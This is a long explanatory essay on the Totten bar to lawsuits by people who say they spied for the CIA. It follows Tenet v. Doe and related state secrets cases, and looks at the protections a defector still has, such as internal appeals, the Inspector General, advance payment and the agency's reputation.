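By 2005 the case had run for more than five years, and no one had shown that it had done any harm. The CIA had cleared each of the couple's filings for publication. McNair had testified that he regularly took part in proceedings involving classified information. He had also said that CIA lawyers used "boilerplate" to draft his statement about the risks, and he could not tell which parts were his own. If Doe was right about his sentence, the foreign service with the best reason to look for him already knew that he had spied. Hale and Alaniz concluded that the case posed no actual risk to national security.

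The government replied that the filings had tested only the couple's side of the case. Anyone can allege that he spied for the CIA, and the agency gives nothing away by letting him publish the allegation. The danger would come when the CIA had to answer or a judge ruled on whether the story was true. A foreign service can learn something from an official acknowledgement that it cannot learn from press reports and rumours. The Department added that details of how the CIA recruited and paid one spy could help an enemy find others.

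This is a good answer to the argument from the filings, but a weaker objection to a closed hearing, in which the CIA would answer only to a judge and to lawyers it had already cleared. The best reply, based on Kleinfeld's reasoning, is that if courts dismissed the invented claims and went on hearing the genuine ones, an observer could learn which was which from the public list of cases. A court could hide the outcome as well, though that would make justice less open. Rehnquist required absolute protection, so reducing the risk was not enough, and he did not consider how much of it such measures would remove.

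He also did not consider that a recruit may "close up like a clam" if he thinks the CIA will stop paying him, just as he may if he thinks a court will expose him. The Department answered that the agency has every reason to protect its reputation for keeping its word. But that incentive works only if recruits hear about broken promises, and the relationship is supposed to stay secret forever. Other people could learn of the Does' complaint because their lawyers had worked without pay on a case that had cost more than $1.6 million by 2004.

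### The two concurrences

Justice Antonin Scalia and Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but disagreed about what kind of rule the Court had applied. Their disagreement started with the Tucker Act, under which the Does may have sued in the wrong court. Under a 1998 precedent, *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, judges must establish their jurisdiction, or power to hear a case, before deciding who should win. The government had not asked the Supreme Court to rule on the Tucker Act. Rehnquist said in a footnote that *Totten* raises a "threshold question" that a court may answer first, because it would make little sense to let the parties exchange evidence about jurisdiction in a case that no judge should be examining.

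Stevens described the ruling as a decision on the merits, reasoning that the couple had no enforceable agreement and so their constitutional and other claims failed too. Scalia rejected that description because he considered the *Totten* bar, "as applied today", to be jurisdictional. Even if it were not, he thought the precedent was so clear that the claims were frivolous.

Whether the bar on these suits is jurisdictional could matter to a recruit who is still negotiating, because parties cannot give a federal court jurisdiction by agreeing to it. If Scalia was right that the bar is jurisdictional, a clause in which the CIA consented to be sued would have no effect, however senior the official who signed it. Rehnquist's phrase "threshold question" leaves open whether such a clause could work, although it seems unlikely that the CIA could waive a rule meant "to preclude judicial inquiry."

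Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wrote that the national interest might sometimes be better served if courts could enforce promises like Lincoln's when less senior officers made them, with procedures to protect sensitive information. If so, he added, "Congress can modify the federal common-law rule announced in *Totten*". Federal common law is law that federal judges make where no statute covers the point, and Congress can ordinarily replace it with a statute. Stevens did not say that Congress should change the rule. He voted to dismiss the Does' suit because he thought the Court should follow its precedent, and he offered no opinion on whether the precedent was a good one.

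Only two Justices signed that passage. Scalia did not dispute it, and the rest of the Court did not mention it. The main objection would be the argument, made by Tallman and the Department, that the Constitution itself leaves the payment of spies to the President. If a court fully accepted this argument, an ordinary statute might not be enough. But Rehnquist rested his opinion on precedent, public policy and the risk of disclosure, and did not say that the Constitution required the rule. In its own brief, the Department also quoted an earlier decision in which the Court said that judges are reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs "unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise".

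## Where the Totten bar stops

The bar that Rehnquist reaffirmed in 2005 covers people who say they spied for the United States. Defence contractors, CIA staff, the families of people who died on secret missions and many others also sue over matters the government wants to keep secret, but courts usually handle their cases under the state secrets privilege.

### The privilege, step by step

The modern rule comes from a case about the crash of a B-29 bomber at Waycross, Georgia, in October 1948. The crew were testing secret electronic equipment when an engine caught fire, and three of the four civilian observers on board died. Their widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Secretary of the Air Force refused to release it because the flight had been highly secret, but the Air Force offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about unclassified matters.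 When the government would not show the report even to the trial judge, he treated negligence as proved and gave judgment for the widows.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson reversed that judgment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) and set out how a claim of privilege should work:

1. The privilege belongs to the government, so a private party can neither claim it nor waive it.
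2. The head of the department that controls the information makes a formal claim, after considering the matter personally.
3. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the further the judge should probe. But a judge who is already satisfied should not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone.
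4. If the claim succeeds, the evidence stays out, however badly the other side needs it.

The trial then continues with the remaining evidence. Vinson thought the widows could probably prove the cause of the crash by questioning the survivors, since nothing suggested that the secret equipment had contributed to it.

A court dismisses a Totten case on the pleadings, the documents in which the parties first set out their positions. No department head has to formally claim a privilege, and no judge weighs the danger of disclosure. The spy also can't turn to other evidence, as the Reynolds plaintiffs could with the surviving crewmen, because the first fact he must prove, that he worked for the government, is itself the secret.

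The judge's check at the third step can be weak. Vinson accepted the Air Force's claim although no judge had read the accident report. According to a FindLaw article, the declassified report contained nothing about secret equipment but did contain evidence that the military's own mistakes had caused the deaths. A spy who faced the privilege instead of the Totten bar would therefore gain less than it might seem, because although some official would have to take responsibility for the claim, the judge might simply believe that official.

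The privilege can also end a case. Judges have dismissed suits because the claimant could not make out a basic case without the missing evidence, because that evidence would have given the defendant a valid defence, or because any further litigation risked disclosure. The result for the claimant is then much the same as under *Totten*, except that it comes later and a judge has considered the particular secret.

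### Covert work

Vu Doc Guong, the commando whose wage claim failed in 1988, made several arguments against applying the bar besides the age of his secrets. He said that the CIA recruited him in November 1962 to blow up ships in North Vietnamese harbours, with a promise that the United States would rescue him if he was captured and, if that failed, keep paying his wages to his wife. North Vietnamese forces captured him in March 1964. His wife's payments stopped a year later, and nobody had rescued him by the time he escaped in January 1980. He sued for about $449,000 in back pay and $21 million for the failure to rescue him.

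Guong argued that *Totten* covered "secret services", whereas sabotage is hardly secret, since everyone can see a ship explode. The judges in the Federal Circuit's *Vu Doc Guong v. United States* (1988) replied that the contract had still been covert. They were right about this, because an explosion does not tell anyone who paid for it. (The Federal Circuit hears appeals from the court that handles contract claims against the government, so its rulings matter a great deal here.)

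Guong also pointed out that former CIA and military officials had described the operations in books and memoirs. The judges answered that those disclosures raised free speech questions and did not change the rule about contracts.

Finally, he suggested that the government could stipulate, or formally agree, that he had worked for a covert CIA unit, and that a judge could hear any remaining secrets in private. The court took this as a concession that he could not win without the secret. That seems fair for the stipulation, which would have required the government to admit what it wanted to hide, but it does not really answer the proposal for a private hearing.

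Judge Nichols agreed with the result but thought Guong "mistook part of the Field decision for all of it". In his view, Justice Field's opinion in Totten had grounds besides secrecy. A claimant can sue only on a contract made by an officer with power to spend regular appropriations, and a promise to pay from a secret fund does not meet that test. Nor can a court award more from the contingent fund than the President is willing to pay. If Nichols was right, a spy whose work had become completely public could still lose his contract claim.

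The trial court also noted that Guong had not said he was an American citizen. A foreigner can generally sue there only if his own country lets Americans sue its government, an obstacle many defectors would share. The Does had become citizens before they sued.

Some years later the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held a hearing on the commandos. Its chairman, Arlen Specter, said that about 500 of them had gone into North Vietnam, starting in 1961, and that the United States appeared to have treated them in a "callous" and "inhumane" way. Senators were able to discuss the programme on the record even though the courts had refused to hear a case brought by one of its members.

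### Someone else's secret

*Monarch Assurance P.L.C. v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2001) involved an Isle of Man company that lent money to a supposed spy but never spied itself. According to the opinion, a British solicitor told Monarch that John Patrick Savage was a senior CIA agent who needed private funds for covert projects in Europe. Monarch lent $8 million. In April 1990 Savage signed a note promising $35 million within four days, but nobody paid.

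Monarch sued the United States. The government argued that Savage was a con man, and that *Totten* barred the suit even if he was not. The trial court refused to dismiss under *Totten* but upheld the government's claim of state secrets privilege, after the CIA's director, John Deutch, filed one public statement and another for the judge alone. The CIA did not have to answer questions about Savage, and the judge drew no conclusion against it from its silence. Monarch could continue its suit with evidence from other sources.

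Monarch found a surprising amount of evidence that Savage worked for the CIA. He had written on what looked like CIA letterhead. Lloyd Cutler, who had served as counsel to two presidents, swore that he had asked current or former CIA officials and heard that a John Patrick Savage had "had a relationship with the Agency". The trial court accepted this as enough, on its face, to show that Savage worked for the CIA. But Monarch also had to show that he had actual authority to borrow $8 million for the United States, and it had little evidence of that beyond Savage's own claims. Before he died, Savage had told the British police that he had never worked for the agency.

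The appeals court agreed that the CIA could stay silent, but ruled that the trial judge should have let Monarch question more than two outside witnesses. It sent the case back so that the company could question four more, though it called the company's chances "quite remote".

The trial court had also ruled against Monarch because it found that Deutch's secret statement showed a complete defence. The appeals judges thought it was too early to rely on that. Monarch could not reply to a document it had never seen, and a foreign service might learn something by comparing cases decided on such statements with cases that were not. Three years later Judge Kleinfeld made a similar point about spies to support dismissing all their cases, whereas the *Monarch* judges used it to support deciding the case on the open evidence.

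The appeals court let stand the refusal to apply *Totten* but did not really explain why it was correct. The most likely reason is that Monarch had no espionage relationship of its own and had never promised silence. Rehnquist's wording in 2005 allows that distinction, since he referred to cases that depend on the claimants' own secret relationship with the government, but Field's broader sentence about "any suit" does not. Either way, *Monarch* is little help to a defector, who always has to prove his own secret relationship.

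### Facts the government will not confirm

The campaigners in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) had no secret relationship with the government, but they still lost in the Supreme Court, partly because of *Totten*. The Navy had built 48 earth-covered magazines at West Loch on Oahu and acknowledged that they could hold nuclear weapons. It would not say whether they did, so the Ninth Circuit ordered it to write a "hypothetical" environmental study that would assume nuclear weapons were there without admitting it.

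The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in an opinion by Justice Rehnquist. He relied mostly on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold properly classified documents. He added that if the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, regulations could require it to study the environmental effects for its own use. But he quoted *Totten* in explaining that no court could check whether the Navy had obeyed. The Navy could thus have a binding duty that nobody outside the government could enforce.

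Justices Harry Blackmun and William Brennan agreed with the result in *Weinberger* but would not have relied on *Totten*, because the Freedom of Information Act already settled the matter. This makes *Weinberger* a weak basis for extending the bar to strangers, and Rehnquist himself later described the bar as applying to "the distinct class of cases that depend upon clandestine spy relationships".

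In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Court again considered facts that the government had not confirmed. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* describes the question as whether a court could compel former CIA contractors to testify over a claim of privilege. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted their evidence for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a suspected CIA prison in Poland. Much of the story was already public, but the Court let the government block the testimony because confirmation by the CIA's own contractors would be close to confirmation by the CIA. For a spy whose story has appeared in the newspapers, the case is another sign that American judges care much more about who confirms a secret than about how many people know it.

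### Admitted relationships with secret details

A court can hear more claims when the government admits that it employed the claimant. For this reason, the covert technician in the 1988 *Webster* case could bring constitutional claims that the Does could not.

In practice, covert staff often lose as well. In *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005), a federal appeals court used the state secrets privilege to end a covert CIA officer's claim of racial discrimination. Another CIA officer, suing under the pseudonym Jacob Abilt, alleged discrimination, retaliation and wrongful dismissal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the CIA's director, John Brennan, claimed the privilege and wrote that the facts of Abilt's employment were "replete with classified information", including most of his colleagues' connection to the CIA. The court dismissed the case. The Federation's *Lawsuit Against CIA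 Dismissed on State Secrets Grounds* describes how a suit by the wife and children of an officer who was still under cover ended in a similar way. The law therefore treats employees and spies differently, but the difference can be small for someone whose whole career was covert.

An employee who works openly is in a better position. Terry Adirim sued the CIA under her own name in 2025 to stop her dismissal. The CIA's *Federal Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion* (2025) cited a term in her employment contract that let the agency dismiss her "for any reason". Whether or not that is a good defence, both sides could argue about the contract's wording in open court, which the Does never managed to do.

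Contractors on secret projects are usually in the same position as Adirim, at least at first. Judge Nichols had written in Guong's case that he would not expect a court to refuse a suit on a regularly awarded defence contract merely because the contract was classified. The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) shows what happens when secrecy obstructs such a suit later.

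In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By the end of 1990 they were almost two years late. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991 and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion it had paid for work it never accepted. The contractors argued that their failure was excused because the government had withheld what it knew about building stealth aircraft.

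To test that defence, the court needed to know what the government had known. The Air Force gave ten members of the contractors' legal team access to secret stealth programmes, and four of them saw the most sensitive parts. But witnesses twice revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to hear, and copies of one transcript circulated for a month before security officials noticed. The trial court then stopped that line of inquiry.

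Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, decided that *Reynolds* did not apply because it concerned only whether particular evidence was admissible. He instead applied the result of the two spy cases. If secrets prevent a court from testing a plausible defence, the court should hear neither that defence nor the claim it answers, and should leave each side with the money and property it held when the suit began. The contractors would therefore keep the $1.35 billion but could not recover the roughly $1.2 billion they had spent beyond the Navy's payments. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the government had been obliged to share what it knew with the contractors.

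Scalia wrote that if the government had paid Lloyd and then sued his estate to get the money back, it would be "the height of injustice" to hear the government's claim and refuse to hear the defence. A spy can therefore probably keep whatever he has already received, which makes money in his own bank account much more secure in law than money he has been promised. Tolkachev's escrow account would not have given him this protection, because the CIA held it.

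Scalia also reasoned that the contractors must have accepted the risk that secrecy would make some disputes impossible to try, and that a clear rule would let future parties plan around it. This reasoning makes sense for two aircraft manufacturers with lawyers and a multibillion-dollar price to adjust, but it is much less convincing for a couple whom intelligence officers have kept in a safe house for nearly twelve hours.

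### Recent cases and proposals for a statute

The plaintiffs in *FBI v. Fazaga* are three members of Muslim communities in Southern California, not the informant in the case, Craig Monteilh. They say the FBI paid him to collect information on Muslims solely because of their religion. They argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets judges examine some surveillance evidence in private, replaced the state secrets privilege in cases like theirs. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in March 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *CAC Reacts to Supreme Court Ruling in FBI v. Fazaga* expressed both disappointment and relief that the Court had gone no further.

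The main remaining question was when a defence that depends on secret evidence should end a case. In *Reversal of State-Secrets Dismissal* (2024), Judge Berzon, who had ruled for the Does in 2003, revived some of the claims. Her court held that the government had not yet shown that losing the privileged evidence would deprive it of a valid defence, or that continuing the case would risk disclosure. According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), the government objected that judges should exclude privileged information, not use it to decide who is right.

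The Supreme Court did not settle this question. In *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga*, an order of 6 April 2026, it vacated the Ninth Circuit's ruling and sent the case back to the trial court because of new facts. The government says that Monteilh has withdrawn his account and now admits he arranged the lawsuit as revenge on the FBI for letting him go to prison once his work ended. If so, his case, like Lloyd's, is a reason for courts to be careful with informants' stories.

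In another recent suit, four Americans who had visited WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange accused the CIA of spying on them. The Dissenter's *Burying The CIA's Assange Secrets* reports that a judge let part of the case go ahead in December 2023 and the CIA then claimed the state secrets privilege. *CIA Gets Remaining Assange Visit Spying Claim Tossed* (Wilson, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed the rest in February 2025 because he could not decide it without going into state secrets. Neither of these disputes was about a promise to an agent, so they do not change the rule in *Tenet v. Doe*.

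Congress could change either rule. Garvey and Liu (2011), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, call the privilege "judicially created", and some members of Congress have wanted to replace it with a statute. In 2008 Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter, who had chaired the commandos' hearing, introduced a State Secrets Protection Act. The bill, which did not pass, would have had judges examine the disputed evidence itself and look for unclassified substitutes, such as a summary.

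A law like that would address the main complaint about *Reynolds*, that no judge read the accident report. It would do little for spies unless it also mentioned the Totten bar, because Rehnquist treated the bar as a separate rule. Opponents could also argue that the Constitution protects the executive's power to withhold documents, a question Vinson noted in 1953 but chose not to answer.

### Who could sue today

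An informant for a police agency has no espionage relationship to keep secret, and American courts have heard informants' claims and sometimes upheld them. The informant's main difficulty, like Monarch's, is showing that the official had actual authority to make the promise. Rehnquist did not define "espionage", so it is less clear whether the Totten bar would apply to an FBI informant who reported on foreign spies.

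The outcome is hardest to predict when the government has officially confirmed an informant's role. In *Mackowski v. United States* (1981), which concerned the woman who said she had spied in Cuba, the judges held that rumour and the government's procedural arguments did not amount to an admission. The *Guong* court cited *Mackowski* for the point that equivocal official statements are not enough. No court appears to have decided what effect an unequivocal statement would have.

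Rehnquist described the core concern of the Totten rule as keeping the informant's relationship with the government secret. Once the government has announced the relationship, that concern no longer applies, and the informant's position is much like that of the technician in *Webster*. But under *Guong* the bar depends on whether the contract was secret when the parties made it, so a later announcement would not lift it. The Court of Federal Claims must follow *Guong*, so a contract claim would probably fail there. A constitutional claim in a district court would have a better chance.

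| Claimant | Probable result | Deciding authority | What no court appears to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret agent abroad | The court dismisses the claim on the pleadings, whatever its legal form | *Totten* (1876) and *Tenet v. Doe* (2005); *Guong* (1988) on sabotage and old secrets | Whether the government could consent to the suit in advance |
| Openly employed CIA officer | The court hears the claim, but the privilege may remove evidence or end the case | *Webster v. Doe* (1988) on constitutional claims; *Reynolds* (1953) on evidence | Whether judges may use privileged evidence to test the government's defence |
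| Contractor on an acknowledged secret project | The court hears the claim; if secrets block a plausible defence, each side keeps what it holds | *General Dynamics* (2011) | Nothing that affects the basic result |
| Informant for a police agency | The court hears the claim, which often depends on the officer's authority | The rule on actual authority in *Monarch* (2001) | Whether the Totten bar covers police informants who report on foreign spies |
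| Informant whose role the government has officially confirmed | Uncertain: a contract claim would probably fail, and a constitutional claim might go ahead | None directly; *Guong* points against the informant and *Webster* in favour | Whether official confirmation lifts the Totten bar |

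## What protects a defector when courts are closed

A spy whom the Totten bar keeps out of court has to rely on the agency that hired him. In the government's 2004 *Brief for the Petitioners*, Clement, Keisler and colleagues argued that he still had some protection because he could try to negotiate payment in advance, take a dispute to the CIA's Inspector General, and count on the agency's interest in a reputation for fairness. The CIA also had an internal appeal process, which the Does went through before they sued.

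### The CIA's internal review

The account of that appeal comes from a statement that Hale swore in February 2000, so it is one side's story.

The CIA first refused the couple's request for help in a letter of June 1997, citing its budget. But the writer said her office "would hope to be flexible" if they needed help in future.

In August, a CIA lawyer switched to arguing that the couple had already received enough, and explained that the agency had assessed the value of their spying afterward. When Hale and Alaniz questioned her, she replied that she "was just a messenger" and did not know the facts. They asked to meet someone who knew the facts and had the power to decide. The CIA refused, but said the couple could appeal to the Director.

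To prepare the appeal, Hale and Alaniz asked for the rules on appeals, the rules of the PL-110 programme, the relevant records up to their level of clearance, and a meeting with the officials responsible. According to Hale, the CIA refused or ignored every request. They had only the "value of services" explanation to go on, so they argued in their appeal that the spying had been valuable, and filed it around 9 December 1997.

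Secrecy does not fully explain these refusals, because the CIA had cleared the two lawyers for this proceeding. William McNair, the CIA records officer, later agreed under oath that a person with the right clearance and a need to know would "absolutely" get access. But he explained that whoever holds the information decides who needs to know it. In the Does' case the CIA held the information, so their opponent decided whether their lawyers needed it.

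A CIA lawyer then told Hale orally that the appeal had failed. The Deputy Director for Operations, who ran the clandestine service, had rejected it, although Hale and Alaniz had addressed it to the Director. McNair testified that, as far as he knew, instructions on what to offer a recruit came from that deputy or someone above him. So the office that rejected the appeal was probably among those that would have approved the promise.

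The couple could appeal once more, to a panel that Hale knew as the Helms Panel, after its chairman, former CIA Director Richard Helms. A CIA lawyer said the agency did not acknowledge that name but did have a final outside review panel. McNair thought it had about five members, mostly former senior government officials. He knew of no regulation on how it worked, but thought there was a letter of instruction.

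Hale and Alaniz asked to appear before the panel, or for the Does to appear, and to question the witnesses, whose identities the CIA could conceal. Apart from a voicemail message from Helms, they got only refusals or silence. The panel heard three people who had helped to recruit, handle or resettle the couple. Hale later read the minutes at a secure site near Washington, and they covered all three witnesses in a few sentences. He thought they badly understated what the Does had done. But according to the minutes, one witness recalled explaining to the couple that PL-110 status was a lifelong commitment to their security. This is the best support for the Does' story in the record, because it came from the CIA's side.

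The Director followed the panel's recommendation and offered the couple a year's benefits. His written decision did not explain why he rejected their arguments. It was not marked classified, but the CIA would not give Hale a copy. An agency lawyer later added a condition that the Does sign away their claims, which the decision had not mentioned. Hale and Alaniz got no answer when they asked whether the Director had ruled on the couple's rights and, if so, how the ruling could depend on the couple giving up those rights.

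The Supreme Court dealt with all this in a footnote, stating only that both appeals were denied. That is a fair summary if an offer conditioned on a release counts as a denial, but it omits the couple's complaint about how the CIA had reached its decisions.

McNair defended the agency's procedures in general but admitted that he did not know what procedure the Does had received. He said the CIA would "lean over backwards" to give people a fair hearing, sometimes further than he advised, and that he would be "truly stunned" to learn that it had not. One of the government's lawyers pointed out that the Does' side had been allowed to make a presentation. This was a real opportunity, but it is hard to write a good appeal without knowing what the panel will decide or on what grounds.

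A future recruit might try to avoid this by asking for a proper review procedure as part of the deal. Clement and colleagues accepted that a spy may seek such assurances because he would know that no court could enforce the agreement, but they added that courts could not enforce the assurances either.

### What the CIA's rules promised

The Does' lawyers saw some of the rules only in September 2000, after they had sued and made a formal request. The CIA released extracts from two regulations, which it called A and B because their real numbers were secret. It had blacked out many of the nouns. McNair explained that "defector" was a problem word and that he could speak more freely about "resettlees".

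The rules grew out of a promise the CIA made to the Justice Department, which had wanted extra precautions before it admitted people under PL-110. In September 1949, a few months after Congress passed the law, CIA Director Roscoe Hillenkoetter assured the Attorney General that nobody the agency brought in would become a "public charge", meaning dependent on public welfare, before becoming a citizen.

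By 1988 the CIA wanted to change this. Its general counsel, Russell Bruemmer, wrote to the Justice Department that some people were putting off citizenship to keep their support, and that this let them "blackmail the CIA". He proposed that the guarantee should end when a person became a citizen or two years after he became eligible, whichever came first. He also wrote that the CIA was obliged to support each person for a reasonable time, and that in cases of illness, age or poverty the commitment "may be for life". But he wanted the CIA to decide this itself, case by case.

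The extracts, which Hale and Alaniz filed with the Supreme Court, cover five versions of the two regulations:

| Version | When support ends | What the CIA may do beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| A, January 1981 | Normally at citizenship, or earlier if the person is self-supporting | Not covered in the extract |
| B, June 1981 | As soon as possible, but the CIA must keep the person off welfare until citizenship or for ten years, whichever is shorter | Continue support if officials find it necessary |
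| A, July 1990 | Normally at citizenship, but possibly earlier | Not covered in the extract |
| B, January 1999 | The CIA's policy is to keep the person off welfare until he is eligible for citizenship | Continue support if it is "operationally warranted" |
| A, June 1999 | Normally when the person is eligible for citizenship, but possibly earlier | Not covered in the extract |

The guarantee became shorter over time, and a defector lost it by becoming a citizen, as the CIA hoped he would. The Does became citizens as soon as the law allowed. When Doe lost his job in 1997, these rules no longer guaranteed him support, though officials could still provide it if they found it necessary.

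Both versions of regulation B also make the "safety and security" of the people concerned a continuing responsibility of the CIA, and allow the agency to spend money on this despite the other limits. The couple's lawyers called this a "continuing obligation" in the brief quoted earlier, but the regulation's word is "responsibility". The difference matters a little because the 1981 version uses "obligation" for the welfare guarantee and "responsibilities" for safety. The lawyers also cited the regulations as the basis for lifelong support on grounds of age or health, but in the papers the CIA released, those grounds appear only in Bruemmer's letter.

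McNair had sworn that no law, regulation or "unstated principle" had ever obliged the CIA to provide "any form of lifetime financial assistance" to people admitted under PL-110. This is consistent with the safety sentence if protection lasts for life and money does not. Hale asked whether the denial would still be true without the word "lifetime". McNair said it would not, because of the guarantee to the Justice Department. He said the regulations did not require other kinds of lifetime assistance either, though the CIA would "by and large" look after a resettled person's safety "when possible". Hale asked what someone could do if the agency refused to protect him, and McNair did not know of any procedure.

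Money and safety are hard to separate in the Does' case, because lack of money drove them back within reach of their old security service. Their rent in Seattle would arguably have been a security expense. The safety sentence seems broad enough to have let the CIA pay it, but the word "may" left that choice to the agency.

In the parts released, neither regulation makes continued support depend on how valuable the person's spying was. Regulation A does require "special value", but only for acceptance into the programme. When the Does appealed in December 1997, the question under regulation B was whether support was necessary. Doe's argument about his age, health and job prospects addressed that question much more closely than the appeal his lawyers wrote. The 1999 wording, which took effect several months before the couple sued, also lets officials consider whether support is useful to the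 agency, but nothing in the record connects that change to their case.

McNair's most important statement was probably that the CIA's only other obligation would be "the individual agreement we had made with the person". In his experience, the agency put such agreements in writing and kept them in the person's file. When Hale asked whether he had read the Does' file, a CIA lawyer told him not to answer. The June 1997 letter had mentioned a "contract", so there may well have been a written one. The CIA's own witness thus described an obligation that rests on a document the agency keeps. A spy who got a copy would have to hide it from his own security service while he stayed in his post.

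### Payment in advance

Payment in advance is the only one of the government's three substitutes that does not depend on how the agency behaves later. After *General Dynamics*, a spy can probably keep whatever he has already received. The following example uses invented numbers to show the value of this.

Suppose that the CIA promises a defector $40,000 at the end of each year for 35 years. The payments add up to $1.4 million, but money that arrives later is worth less because the defector cannot invest it in the meantime. If he could earn 3 percent a year, the whole series is worth:

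$40,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻³⁵) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $859,000 today

Now suppose he sees a 5 percent chance each year that the support will end for good. His chance of receiving the first payment is 95 percent, his chance of receiving the second is 0.95², and so on. For each year he waits, he therefore has to multiply the payment by 0.95 as well as divide it by 1.03. The series is then worth only about $447,000. He has roughly a one in six chance of receiving all 35 payments, and by the fourteenth year the support is more likely than not to have stopped. With a 2 percent risk each year, the promise would be worth about $647,000.

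The gap between $859,000 and $447,000 hurts the CIA as well as the defector. If the agency fully intends to pay, it will spend the equivalent of $859,000 on a promise that the recruit values at only $447,000. Both would do better with a single advance payment of, say, $600,000, which is more than the recruit thinks the promise is worth and less than the CIA planned to spend.

An agency will often refuse to pay in advance, mainly because the recruit may be lying. The CIA cannot sue a spy who invents reports. Clement and colleagues cited a Senate report on a fabricator who had provided unreliable information about the Iraqi government. If one recruit in four took the $859,000 and delivered nothing, each useful spy would cost the agency about $1.15 million. The CIA wants to see the work before it pays, the recruit wants the money before he risks his life, and neither can take the other to court.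 Paying in instalments as the work goes on, as the CIA did with Tolkachev, shares the risk between them.

A spy also needs somewhere to keep the money. John Doe's own security service was watching him, so a large sum would have been dangerous to hold, and he could hardly have spent it. If the CIA keeps the money until a spy leaves, the spy is again relying on a promise.

Defectors need some kinds of help besides money. Doe said the CIA used to explain his real background to senior managers at firms that might hire him, but stopped when he needed a job in 1997. Nobody else could credibly explain his background, and he could not have bought that help in advance.

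The couple's "safety net" was a kind of insurance. It suited people who wanted to work, and it would usually cost the CIA less than a fixed income for life. But its value depends on whether the defector later loses his job or falls ill, so it is hard to agree on a fair price in advance.

A recruit also needs some bargaining power to get money up front, and the Does, by their account, had very little while they were in the CIA's safe house.

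### The Inspector General and Congress

An inspector general is an official inside an agency who investigates complaints and reports the findings. Hale and Alaniz asked for an independent review by the CIA's Inspector General when they filed their appeal in December 1997, and later repeated the request. Hale did not know of any review that followed.

In 2004 the government told the Supreme Court, in its request for a hearing, that people like the Does could go to the Inspector General. Hale and Alaniz replied that this was inaccurate, at least in their case, and said they had asked the government to withdraw the argument. Clement and colleagues repeated it in their main brief, writing that sources "can raise their disputes" with that office. This may be true, since anyone can write to the office, but it does not establish that the office has to investigate.

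The Inspector General may do more good by examining the whole programme, which can reveal a pattern that no single defector would notice, such as an appeals panel without written rules. McNair had heard that the office reviewed the treatment of resettled people in the 1980s, and thought he had read parts of its report. But an inspector general cannot normally order an agency to pay anybody.

Members of Congress can also ask questions, although the government did not list them as a protection. Hale remembered one paper that the CIA showed him as the agency's reply to a US Senate staff member. It had no classification marking, and in it the CIA stated that it had given the Does PL-110 status. If he remembered correctly, the agency had confirmed to the Senate part of what it would not confirm or deny in court. The enquiry apparently did not get the Does any money.

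### Reputation

The government's last substitute for the courts is the CIA's self-interest, which is the most persuasive in theory. The CIA needs foreigners to risk their lives for it, so it has what Clement and colleagues called an "obvious incentive" to honour its commitments.

Some evidence suggests that the CIA supports defectors even when courts can't make it do so. By Doe's account, the CIA supported the couple for years, even after he found a job. Bruemmer told the Justice Department that the CIA generally spent far more on the people it chose to support than was needed to keep them off welfare. McNair said "We meet our obligations" when Hale asked him about the agency's unstated principles.

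The best evidence that recruits pay attention to how defectors are treated comes from Congress. *Federal government's handling of Soviet and Communist bloc defectors* (1987) records three days of hearings that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held that October. The Does' lawyers filed extracts from it with the Supreme Court. The subcommittee's staff warned that America's failings in its treatment of defectors could discourage others, and that the Soviet bloc used those failings in its propaganda. They thought this also affected the intelligence officers the CIA most wanted, because would-be defectors look at how earlier ones have fared.

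This supports the government's premise, but it also means that concern for reputation had not been enough to prevent the failings. At the hearings, a Mr Geimer spoke for Jamestown, a private group that helped high-level defectors. He described a former Soviet diplomat who repaired refrigeration equipment at night to pay for his studies, and an Ethiopian ambassador who did menial work until he was no longer physically able to. Most of the people Jamestown helped had no government support and, as far as the testimony shows, had not been promised any. Their hardship is therefore weak evidence that the CIA breaks its word. It may still have looked bad to an official in Moscow who was thinking of leaving and could not tell which defectors had been promised support.

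Geimer also told the senators that PL-110 required the government to support for life anyone who defected with important intelligence, but the law contains no such requirement. If someone who worked with defectors for a living believed this, the Does could easily have believed it when, by their account, CIA officers told them the same thing. The agency's reputation for supporting defectors exceeded its legal commitments. That reputation helps with recruitment but does not protect a defector whose support has stopped.

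The government's argument depends on recruits hearing about broken promises. Defectors who live under their own names can write books and talk to senators, but those with new identities, who depend most on the CIA, can hardly complain in public without exposing themselves. Recruits in the Soviet bloc would often have heard about American failings from their own governments, which they had good reason not to believe. By making suits like the Does' pointless, the Totten bar removes both a remedy and one of the few ways recruits could learn of broken promises.

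Secrecy also reduces the reward for keeping a promise. If the CIA had quietly resumed the Does' stipend, hardly anyone would have known to give it credit. The money was not large. Thirty years at the old rate of $27,000 would have come to $810,000, about half of what the couple's lawyers said their own unpaid work had cost by 2004. The CIA may have worried more that paying people who threaten to sue could encourage others to do the same. Even an agency that wants recruits to see it as generous may want to look tough to people it has already resettled.

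A broken promise also does not affect all officials equally. The office that cited "budget constraints" in 1997 saved money immediately. If its decision ever deterred a recruit, a case officer abroad would lose that recruit years later and might never know why.

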